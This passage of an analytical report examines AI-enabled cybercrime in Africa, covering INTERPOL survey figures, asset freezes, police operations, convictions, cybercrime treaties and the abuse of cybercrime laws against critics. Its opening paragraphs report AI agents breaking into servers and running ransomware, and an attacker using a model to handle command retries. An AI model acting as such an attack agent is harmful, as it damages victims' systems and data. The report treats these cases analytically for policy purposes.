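The agent also failed to save the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a common example in programming documentation. It is also a working address, but Sysdig couldn't tell whether the attacker controlled it, so the attacker may have had no way to collect the ransom.

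In September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group attacked a group of UK schools and stole financial data (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*). Baciu found signs of both a person and an AI agent. In nine cases where the attacker retried a command, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was small or a complete rewrite. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person chose the tasks and a model handled the retries. But Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's computer, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying commands from a chatbot by hand.

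None of these accounts identifies an African victim or offender. Clark doesn't name the victim or its country, and CyberScoop lists the kinds of organisations attacked with Claude but not where they were. Sophos says the unnamed group it describes affects organisations globally, so some victims may be in Africa. African cases may also go unnoticed where security companies have few customers.

### What has changed since the 2025 survey

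INTERPOL's survey covers a period that ended before the Sysdig and Bitdefender cases. In August 2025, the New York University prototype needed a computer that someone had already infected. Less than a year later, an agent broke into a real server and then attacked another. The prototype and the agent used different models under different conditions, so comparing them doesn't measure progress precisely. But AI models have become much better at programming and at long tasks since 2025, so the limits of that year's tools are a poor guide to what criminals can do now.

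Jetton's statement therefore more plausibly describes what criminals can do with AI in 2026 than what they usually did in Africa in 2025. Criminals have used AI for reconnaissance, extortion and work on evading security software, and experiments show that it can write effective phishing emails. No published evidence shows that AI automated all of these stages in even one attack in Africa, let alone in most attacks there.

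The risk to African organisations could still grow quickly, because an AI agent doesn't need new techniques. The agent Clark describes relied partly on weaknesses that had been public for years. INTERPOL says the Shadowserver Foundation found more than 6,000 vulnerabilities across Africa in 2025, and describes them as well documented and easy to exploit.

Ordinary scanners could already find vulnerable systems cheaply. But after a break-in, a person usually had to search the network, steal the useful data and deal with errors, which made many small organisations unprofitable targets. Raz and colleagues argue that removing the human operator could make lower-value targets worth attacking. Even if it has little money to steal, a clinic or local government office with an old, unpatched server may therefore face more danger from AI agents than a large bank with a security team.

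## What police and lawmakers can do

Most of the obstacles African police face in cybercrime investigations are the same whether or not the offender used AI. Police are short of equipment for examining phones, and banks often can't freeze an account without a court order that takes weeks. Existing laws cover most fraud committed with AI. Some governments have also used cybercrime laws against their critics, which is a reason to be careful about adding new offences.

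### AI readiness in the survey

INTERPOL calls AI readiness among African police "alarmingly low" but doesn't define the term. Its survey asked about two different abilities: understanding how criminals use AI, and using AI in police work. An officer who can spot a face swap may have no AI software, and an agency with AI software may have nobody who can spot a face swap. Other results in the same chapters concern shortages that affect any cybercrime case:

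| Survey result | Share | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts with advanced AI expertise | 8% | AI |
| Forensic units with a working knowledge of AI-driven threats | 22% | AI |
| Agencies using AI for threat detection | 33% | AI |
| Agencies naming lack of expertise as the main barrier to adopting AI tools | 92% | AI |
| Agencies short of digital forensics tools | 94% | Any case |
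| Agencies short of money, vehicles, phone-tracking equipment and specialists | 78% | Any case |
| Agencies reporting slow data exchange with other agencies | 72% | Any case |
| Countries with more than 100 people in their cybercrime unit | 17% | Any case |

If these are shares of the 36 countries, as the survey's other percentages seem to be, 34 countries lack forensic tools and 11 use AI for forensics and open-source research. At least nine countries must then use AI and still lack forensic tools, so AI software evidently hasn't solved their equipment problem.

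The most useful purchase for a small unit is probably a kit for extracting data from phones. It helps investigate SIM swaps, romance scams and loan fraud, and it can recover the chatbot conversations that prove an offender used AI. A deepfake detector helps only when investigators have a suspicious recording. INTERPOL recommends prioritizing both, along with tools for tracing cryptocurrency, but many cybercrime units have fewer than ten people and can't learn to use all of these tools at once.

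Training in AI can be short and cheap by comparison. INTERPOL wants all police officers, prosecutors and judges to receive it every year. Judges need it partly because a defendant may claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake. INTERPOL already trains investigators before its operations. Edmund Goh, the head of its Asian cybercrime desk, says in INTERPOL's *Spotlight Cybercrime Impact* that it adapts the training and tools to each country and to the cases police will be working on. Such training seems more useful than a general course on AI because officers can apply it within weeks.

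Getting countries to cooperate may be a bigger obstacle than any of these shortages. INTERPOL writes that 89% of respondents named it as the most significant barrier to successful investigations, but also that only half of the countries report significant challenges in cases that involve several jurisdictions. Respondents may have been allowed to name several barriers, in which case the 89% shows that the problem is common but not that it is the worst.

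### How delay loses the money

Police can freeze stolen money only while it is still in an account they can find. In July 2024, criminals posing as a supplier persuaded a company in Singapore to send USD 42.3 million to a bank account in Timor-Leste. The company discovered the fraud four days later, when the real supplier said it hadn't been paid.

The Singapore police then used I-GRIP, INTERPOL's system for urgent requests to stop a payment, to contact the authorities in Timor-Leste. Two days later they learned that USD 39 million had been found and withheld, according to Security on Screen's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. Police in Timor-Leste arrested seven suspects and recovered more than USD 2 million of the rest.

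About 92% of the money was still in the account six days after the transfer, so the gang was either slow or had trouble moving such a large sum. Other gangs move faster. INTERPOL says the group behind the Kenyan card fraud that police investigated during the first Operation Serengeti "promptly redistributed" the USD 8.6 million through SWIFT, the network banks use for international transfers.

In many African countries, a victim who reports a fraud quickly may still lose the money while waiting for a court order. INTERPOL's 2026 report says banks could detect suspicious transactions but had no authority to freeze accounts without court orders, which often took "weeks to months". Phone companies also often refuse to release SIM-swap records without a court order. I-GRIP can't remove this delay because it only carries the request from one police force to another. Whether the bank may act on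 the request depends on the receiving country's law.

The longer it takes to freeze an account, the less money can be saved. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster receives USD 300,000 and money mules withdraw a third of the remaining balance every day. Freezing the account saves about USD 133,000 after two days, about USD 18,000 after a week, and about USD 60 after three weeks.

Some African authorities have acted much faster. In the Senegalese petroleum company case, they froze the receiving accounts before anyone could withdraw the money. In Cameroon, two victims reported a scam on a vehicle sales platform, and the authorities issued an emergency bank freeze within hours, according to INTERPOL.

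Court orders protect people from mistaken or abusive freezes, but most of the benefit of a freeze comes in the first two or three days. A reasonable compromise would be to let a bank hold a suspicious payment for that long and require a judge's approval for anything longer.

Police can ask a cryptocurrency's issuer to freeze stolen funds, but only if the currency has an issuer that can block wallets, and Bitcoin doesn't. Peoples Gazette, a Nigerian newspaper, describes a US investigation of business email compromise (BEC) in which USD 1,353,400 from one victim passed through a laundering network before someone converted it into USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The US Secret Service traced proceeds of such scams to three wallets, and Tether, the company that issues USDT, froze them at its request. Investigators also found that an account linked to the case had been opened in Nigeria.

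INTERPOL has been developing its own system for stopping payments since 2022, when it piloted the system during an operation against West African crime groups. Rory Corcoran, the head of INTERPOL's financial crime centre, says in its *International crackdown on West-African financial crime rings* that speed is crucial because the money otherwise ends up with money mules abroad. More recently, Thai police seized USD 6.6 million after a gang of Thai and West African nationals deceived a Japanese company, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*. The seizure was Thailand's largest recovery from a single case.

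A trial comes much later and usually recovers less money. Investigators need bank, phone and email records in a form the court will accept, often from several countries. INTERPOL says online scam cases often collapse before trial because of gaps in the law and shortages of staff and tools.

When a case does reach court, the sentence can be severe. A US court gave James Junior Aliyu, a Nigerian member of an email fraud ring, 90 months in prison, according to The Record's *US sentences Nigerian national to 7 years in $6 million email fraud*. The court also ordered him to forfeit USD 1.2 million and pay USD 2.4 million in restitution. Full restitution would cover only 40% of the USD 6 million fraud. In the Singapore case, the authorities secured about 97% of the money within weeks.

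### Arrests in five operations

INTERPOL has coordinated five large operations against cybercrime in Africa since June 2025:

| Operation | Dates | African countries | Arrests | Money recovered | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti 2.0 | June to August 2025 | 18 | 1,209 | USD 97.4 million | 20% |
| Contender 3.0 | July to August 2025 | 14 | 260 | No total given | |
| Sentinel | October to November 2025 | 19 | 574 | USD 3 million | 14% |
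| Red Card 2.0 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 16 | 651 | USD 4.3 million | 10% |
| Serengeti III | June to August 2026 | 20 | 1,462 | USD 105 million | 27% |

The last column is calculated from INTERPOL's figures and may include money that did not belong to victims. In Serengeti 2.0, Angola confiscated equipment worth more than USD 37 million from illegal cryptocurrency mines, which the government planned to use for the power supply. If INTERPOL included this equipment in the USD 97.4 million, the rest is only about 12% of the losses.

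The first four operations led to 2,694 arrests, counting the announced 1,209 for Serengeti 2.0 rather than the 120 in the 2026 report, which appears to be a misprint. The total could be slightly too high, since some arrests may be counted twice: Contender 3.0 took place while Serengeti 2.0 was under way, and several countries took part in both.

The report also wrongly says that police recovered an estimated USD 2.8 million in Contender 3.0, an operation against romance scams and sextortion. According to INTERPOL's *260 suspected scammers arrested in pan-African cybercrime operation* (2025), 1,463 victims lost that amount. The only recovery the announcement mentions is USD 70,000 in Ghana, where victims had lost USD 450,000.

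Serengeti III is the newest of the five operations and the largest by arrests. A quarter of those arrests were in Uganda, where police arrested 365 foreign nationals in two fraud rings that used call centres and fake trading platforms to sell worthless investments to pensioners in Asia, according to *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million* (Pogorelec, 2026). Because these victims aren't African, their losses count towards the operation's total but not Africa's.

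INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026) says that losses from cybercrime are continuing to rise. But the losses linked to the operation were just over USD 385 million, compared with about USD 485 million for Serengeti 2.0, and the number of victims fell by a quarter to 65,929. If these totals measured annual losses, as the 2026 report assumes, losses would have fallen by a fifth. Like the earlier rise, this fall is poor evidence of how crime in Africa is changing.

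The operations also offer little evidence about AI. INTERPOL's announcements of Contender 3.0, Sentinel and Red Card 2.0 describe about a dozen cases and don't mention AI in any of them. In the Ghanaian romance scams, for example, the suspects used "stolen images", not AI-generated ones. INTERPOL's *Major operation in Africa targeting online scams nets 651 arrests* (2026) describes a Nigerian gang that used compromised staff logins to get into a phone company's internal system and stole airtime and data to resell.

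Pogorelec's descriptions of the Serengeti III cases don't mention AI either. In allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), a Radio France Internationale article on the operation, the cybersecurity consultant Franck Kié says that AI multiplies criminals' abilities and makes impersonation easier. That is plausible, but it is a general comment, not a finding from the operation. The article also says a Nigerian network gained access to more than two million business email addresses. Pogorelec describes one suspect who collected about 2.1 million addresses, which is far less serious than getting into that many mailboxes.

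Operation Jackal IV targeted West African crime groups in 22 countries from November 2025 to June 2026. It led to 58 arrests and identified 263 suspects, according to INTERPOL's *58 arrests in global effort to dismantle West African organized crime groups* (2026). Arrest totals aren't a good way to compare operations, because those that follow money through several countries may produce fewer arrests than raids on call centres but can reach people higher up in a gang.

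### Convictions after the Lagos raid

INTERPOL advises national police to track how many cases they resolve and how often courts admit their evidence. Its own report gives no conviction total for any of the five operations, in which police made 4,156 arrests. Many of the cases are probably still open, but later figures are needed to show how many arrests led to a conviction.

The best-documented convictions come from a Nigerian raid that wasn't part of these operations. In December 2024, Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC) arrested 792 people over cryptocurrency and romance fraud run from a seven-storey building in Lagos. Arise News reports that 193 of them were foreigners. By October 2025, Nigeria had convicted and deported 192 foreigners, according to Nairametrics (2025).

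Many of these convictions came quickly because of plea bargains. The EFCC (2025) announced one-year sentences for 17 Chinese nationals in June 2025, six months after the raid. Another group received the same term and a fine of 1 million naira (about USD 650) each, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. The trial of Friday Audu and three others accused of leading the syndicate was still going on at the time.

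A year in prison and a small fine may not deter anyone who earns well from fraud. But many of the foreigners may have been ordinary workers, and trying nearly 200 people separately could have taken the courts years. The penalties for more senior members seem much heavier. In February 2026, a judge sentenced two other Chinese defendants to 46 years each in a case involving more than 3.4 billion naira and USD 2.5 million, according to First Daily's *EFCC Secures 46-Year Jail Terms For Chinese Fraudsters* (2026). If the 46 years is the sum of terms that run at the same time, they will serve far less.

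The charges included using young Nigerians to impersonate foreigners, work that a gang could now largely give to chatbots.

### The three treaties

Cybercrime treaties mainly commit countries to outlawing the same acts and set up ways for them to request evidence from one another. Countries often help only if the act is a crime in both places, so a gap in one country's law can block an investigation in another.

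| | Malabo Convention | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted by | African Union, 2014 | Council of Europe, 2001 | UN General Assembly, 2024 |
| In force | Since June 2023 | Since 2004 | After 40 ratifications |
| African countries | 15 had ratified when it took effect | 13 have ratified | 21 have signed |

The figures for the Budapest and UN conventions come from INTERPOL's June 2026 report. A country that has signed the UN convention but not ratified it has shown that it intends to join, but the convention doesn't bind it yet.

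The Malabo Convention covers the broadest subject matter of the three. It requires countries to regulate electronic commerce, protect personal data through an independent authority and criminalise cybercrime. They must also criminalise fraud involving computer data and, in fraud cases, treat the use of information technology as an aggravating circumstance. The convention gives less detail on how police should obtain evidence from abroad.

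The Budapest Convention is more practical for investigators. Countries must be able to quickly order a company to preserve data before it is deleted. They must also keep a contact point open day and night for urgent foreign requests, though it isn't much help if nobody there can order a company to preserve data. Countries may also share useful information with each other without waiting for a request. INTERPOL says countries that have ratified the treaty still apply the provisions on contact points and unrequested sharing inconsistently.

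The UN convention, which countries began signing in Hanoi in October 2025, contains similar tools and is open to every country. It also lets countries share electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. This could help in kidnapping or trafficking cases where the evidence is on a phone. But the broad definition worries human rights groups, because a country can set a four-year sentence for acts that others consider free speech.

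National laws matter more than treaties in daily police work. In INTERPOL's survey, 83% of countries had a dedicated cybercrime law. INTERPOL also says that 17 countries passed or amended such laws in 2025, but it describes the progress of only eight. Four of those entries, for Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, South Sudan and Zambia, include a law or bill. The entries for Angola, Burkina Faso, Mauritius and Senegal cover strategies, budgets, new agencies or online platforms. Other countries may make up the 17, but INTERPOL doesn't name them.

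### Whether existing laws cover AI

Whitehead (2026), in *INTERPOL Ties AI to 55% of African Cybercrime*, says the "harder problem" is that Africa's treaties predate the technology. If "the technology" means today's generative AI, the Budapest and Malabo conventions do predate it, but the General Assembly adopted the UN convention two years after the release of ChatGPT.

A law's age matters less if it defines the offence by what the offender did rather than the tool used. Fraud generally means dishonestly deceiving someone to gain money or cause a loss. A criminal who clones a finance director's voice to order a payment has done this, and so has one who imitates the voice without software. The UN convention's article on fraud covers using a computer system to deceive a person into doing something they otherwise wouldn't have done, which describes most online scams, with or without AI.

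The Budapest Convention's fraud article covers only losses caused by entering or changing data or by interfering with a computer system. It is debatable whether this includes a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, but the treaty sets a minimum, and national fraud laws usually cover such calls anyway. The treaty also requires countries to criminalise computer-related forgery, which means producing false data with the intent that others treat it as genuine for legal purposes. An AI-generated ID card sent to a bank seems to fit this definition well, although the treaty dates from 2001.

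Fabricated intimate images are a more serious gap. The UN convention requires countries to act against people who share intimate images without consent, but it defines these as recordings of something that was private "at the time of the recording". A generated image doesn't fit this definition because it shows an event that never happened. Blackmail with a fake image would still be extortion in most countries, but sharing the image without demanding money might not be a crime. Lawmakers can fix this with a clause that covers images made to look like a real person.

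INTERPOL also objects that some countries' cybercrime laws don't cover the creation of deepfakes, a gap it says creates "safe havens". This objection is weaker, because film studios and satirists also make deepfakes, and a criminal who uses one to steal money can already be charged with fraud. A ban on creating deepfakes would mostly add cases in which nobody has been deceived yet.

In the survey, 31% of countries called for urgent legal reform, and INTERPOL lists criminalising AI-facilitated fraud among the areas that need it. A separate offence could make convictions harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant used AI, which is often impossible from the victim's evidence alone. For ordinary fraud, they only have to prove the deception. If lawmakers want heavier penalties for using AI, they could let judges consider it at sentencing, so that a fraudster can still be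 convicted when AI use can't be proved.

The strongest argument for new law concerns evidence rather than offences. Police may need a suspect's chatbot history from a company in another country, and the company may delete it within weeks. Reforms in the other two areas on INTERPOL's list, preserving digital evidence and getting access to data across borders, would help here and just as much in cases without AI.

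### When governments use cybercrime laws against critics

INTERPOL recommends giving police more data and surveillance equipment. It wants phone companies and payment apps to retain data for fraud investigations, everyone who registers a SIM card to undergo biometric checks, and budgets to include IMSI catchers. These devices imitate a phone mast and identify every phone nearby, so they can locate a fraudster but can also show who attended a protest. INTERPOL asks for safeguards and audits only for a proposed regional system for sharing data. Its recommendations don't mention freedom of expression or a judge's approval for surveillance.

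Human rights groups object that governments already use cybercrime laws to silence people. Kenya's 2018 law, for example, makes it a crime to publish false information. In June 2025, Kenyan police arrested Albert Ojwang, a teacher and blogger, over posts about a senior police officer, and he died in custody within about a day. Police first said he had hit his head against a cell wall, but a government pathologist found injuries that pointed to an assault. Prosecutors later charged several people, including police officers, with murder.

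Kenyan police had also arrested Rose Njeri, a software developer, for making a website that helped people email parliament with objections to a tax bill. Prosecutors accused her of interfering with a computer system. A magistrate threw out the case because the charges didn't describe an offence. Her case shows that prosecutors can read a provision meant for attacks on computers broadly enough to charge someone for ordinary political activity.

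In October 2025, Kenya's president, William Ruto, signed amendments to the country's cybercrime law that address SIM swaps but also widen the offence of online harassment and let officials order websites blocked. The government said the changes would protect people from abuse, fraud and extremist material. A week later, the High Court suspended parts of the harassment provision after the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the activist Reuben Kigame challenged it.

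INTERPOL's 2026 report lists the Kenyan amendments as progress and mentions only SIM swaps and scam calls. It cites a law firm's article titled "Kenya's New Cybercrimes Law: Progress or Overreach?" but doesn't discuss the overreach. The report also describes attacks on Tanzanian government social media accounts before the election as attempts to disrupt "digital civic engagement", but doesn't mention that Tanzania blocked access to X, although the block is in the title of the article it cites.

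Nigeria's cybercrime law defined cyberstalking so broadly that it included messages that caused annoyance. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, found that this offence violated freedom of expression, and Nigeria narrowed it in 2024. A few months later, police held the journalist Daniel Ojukwu for more than a week over an article about alleged misuse of public money. Police said they were acting on a complaint that he had broken the cybercrime law.

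In September 2025, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency charged the activist and former presidential candidate Omoyele Sowore under the same law after he called President Bola Tinubu a criminal online. The agency argued that the statement was false and could cause disorder, which is close to the law's own wording. Although lawmakers narrowed that wording in 2024, it still covers messages that the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order, which evidently leaves enough room to prosecute political insults.

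The governments reasonably argue that harassment and false information can do real harm, and that police need a law to act against them. But prosecuting the frauds INTERPOL describes doesn't require any of the disputed offences. Lawmakers could keep the provisions on fraud, illegal access and preserving evidence while removing those on false news and annoyance. This might also improve police cooperation, since countries may refuse to help if they suspect a request is political. The UN convention allows such refusals, but the receiving country first has to recognise that the request is political.

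### Which preventive measures work

Tanzania's stricter enforcement of SIM registration is the main preventive measure for which INTERPOL gives a result, a reported 19% fall in fraud attempts. Registration ties each phone number to an identified person, which makes it harder for scammers to buy many anonymous SIM cards. INTERPOL cites a newspaper article from late July 2025, so the figure can't be a comparison of all of 2025 with 2024.

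The better reporting mentioned in the article's headline would normally push the recorded number up, so a fall despite it would be a fairly good sign. But INTERPOL also reports that identity fraud moved to Tanzania, among other places, in 2025, and that the country saw a pattern of SIM swaps similar to Kenya's. Attempts could have fallen for one kind of fraud and risen for another, or fallen early in the year and risen later. The 19% is therefore weak evidence that registration works.

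Nigeria went further by linking SIM cards to national identity numbers. INTERPOL says this "significantly reduced fraud" in 2024, but the title of its source mentions only that the policy erased 59.7 million phone lines. Some of those lines presumably belonged to scammers, and many others to people who had a second SIM or no identity number. INTERPOL adds that criminals adapted quickly and that the hotspots moved to Cameroon, Mali and Tanzania. If so, part of Nigeria's improvement may have come from fraud moving to other countries.

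Registration also does little against a SIM swap by a bribed phone company employee, because the number is already registered to the victim. It would help more if banks refused to send codes to a SIM card for the first day or two after a swap, which would give the victim time to notice that their phone had stopped working.

The evidence for public awareness campaigns is even weaker. Ghana sent out vans to demonstrate phone security, South Africa used a WhatsApp learning bot, and Kenya told people never to share PINs or one-time passwords. INTERPOL describes these campaigns but doesn't say whether fewer people fell for scams afterwards. Governments could find out cheaply by starting a campaign in some districts a few months before others and comparing reported losses.

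Police can also help victims after an attack. During Operation Sentinel, Ghanaian authorities analysed the ransomware that had encrypted 100 terabytes of a financial institution's data and built a tool that recovered nearly 30 terabytes. INTERPOL and the Dutch police have started pilot programmes to steer young offenders away from cybercrime, but have not published results for Africa.

The evidence is clearest for fast freezes, because the amount saved is visible in the account. The USD 7.9 million that Senegalese authorities stopped is almost twice what police in 16 countries recovered in the eight weeks of Operation Red Card 2.0.
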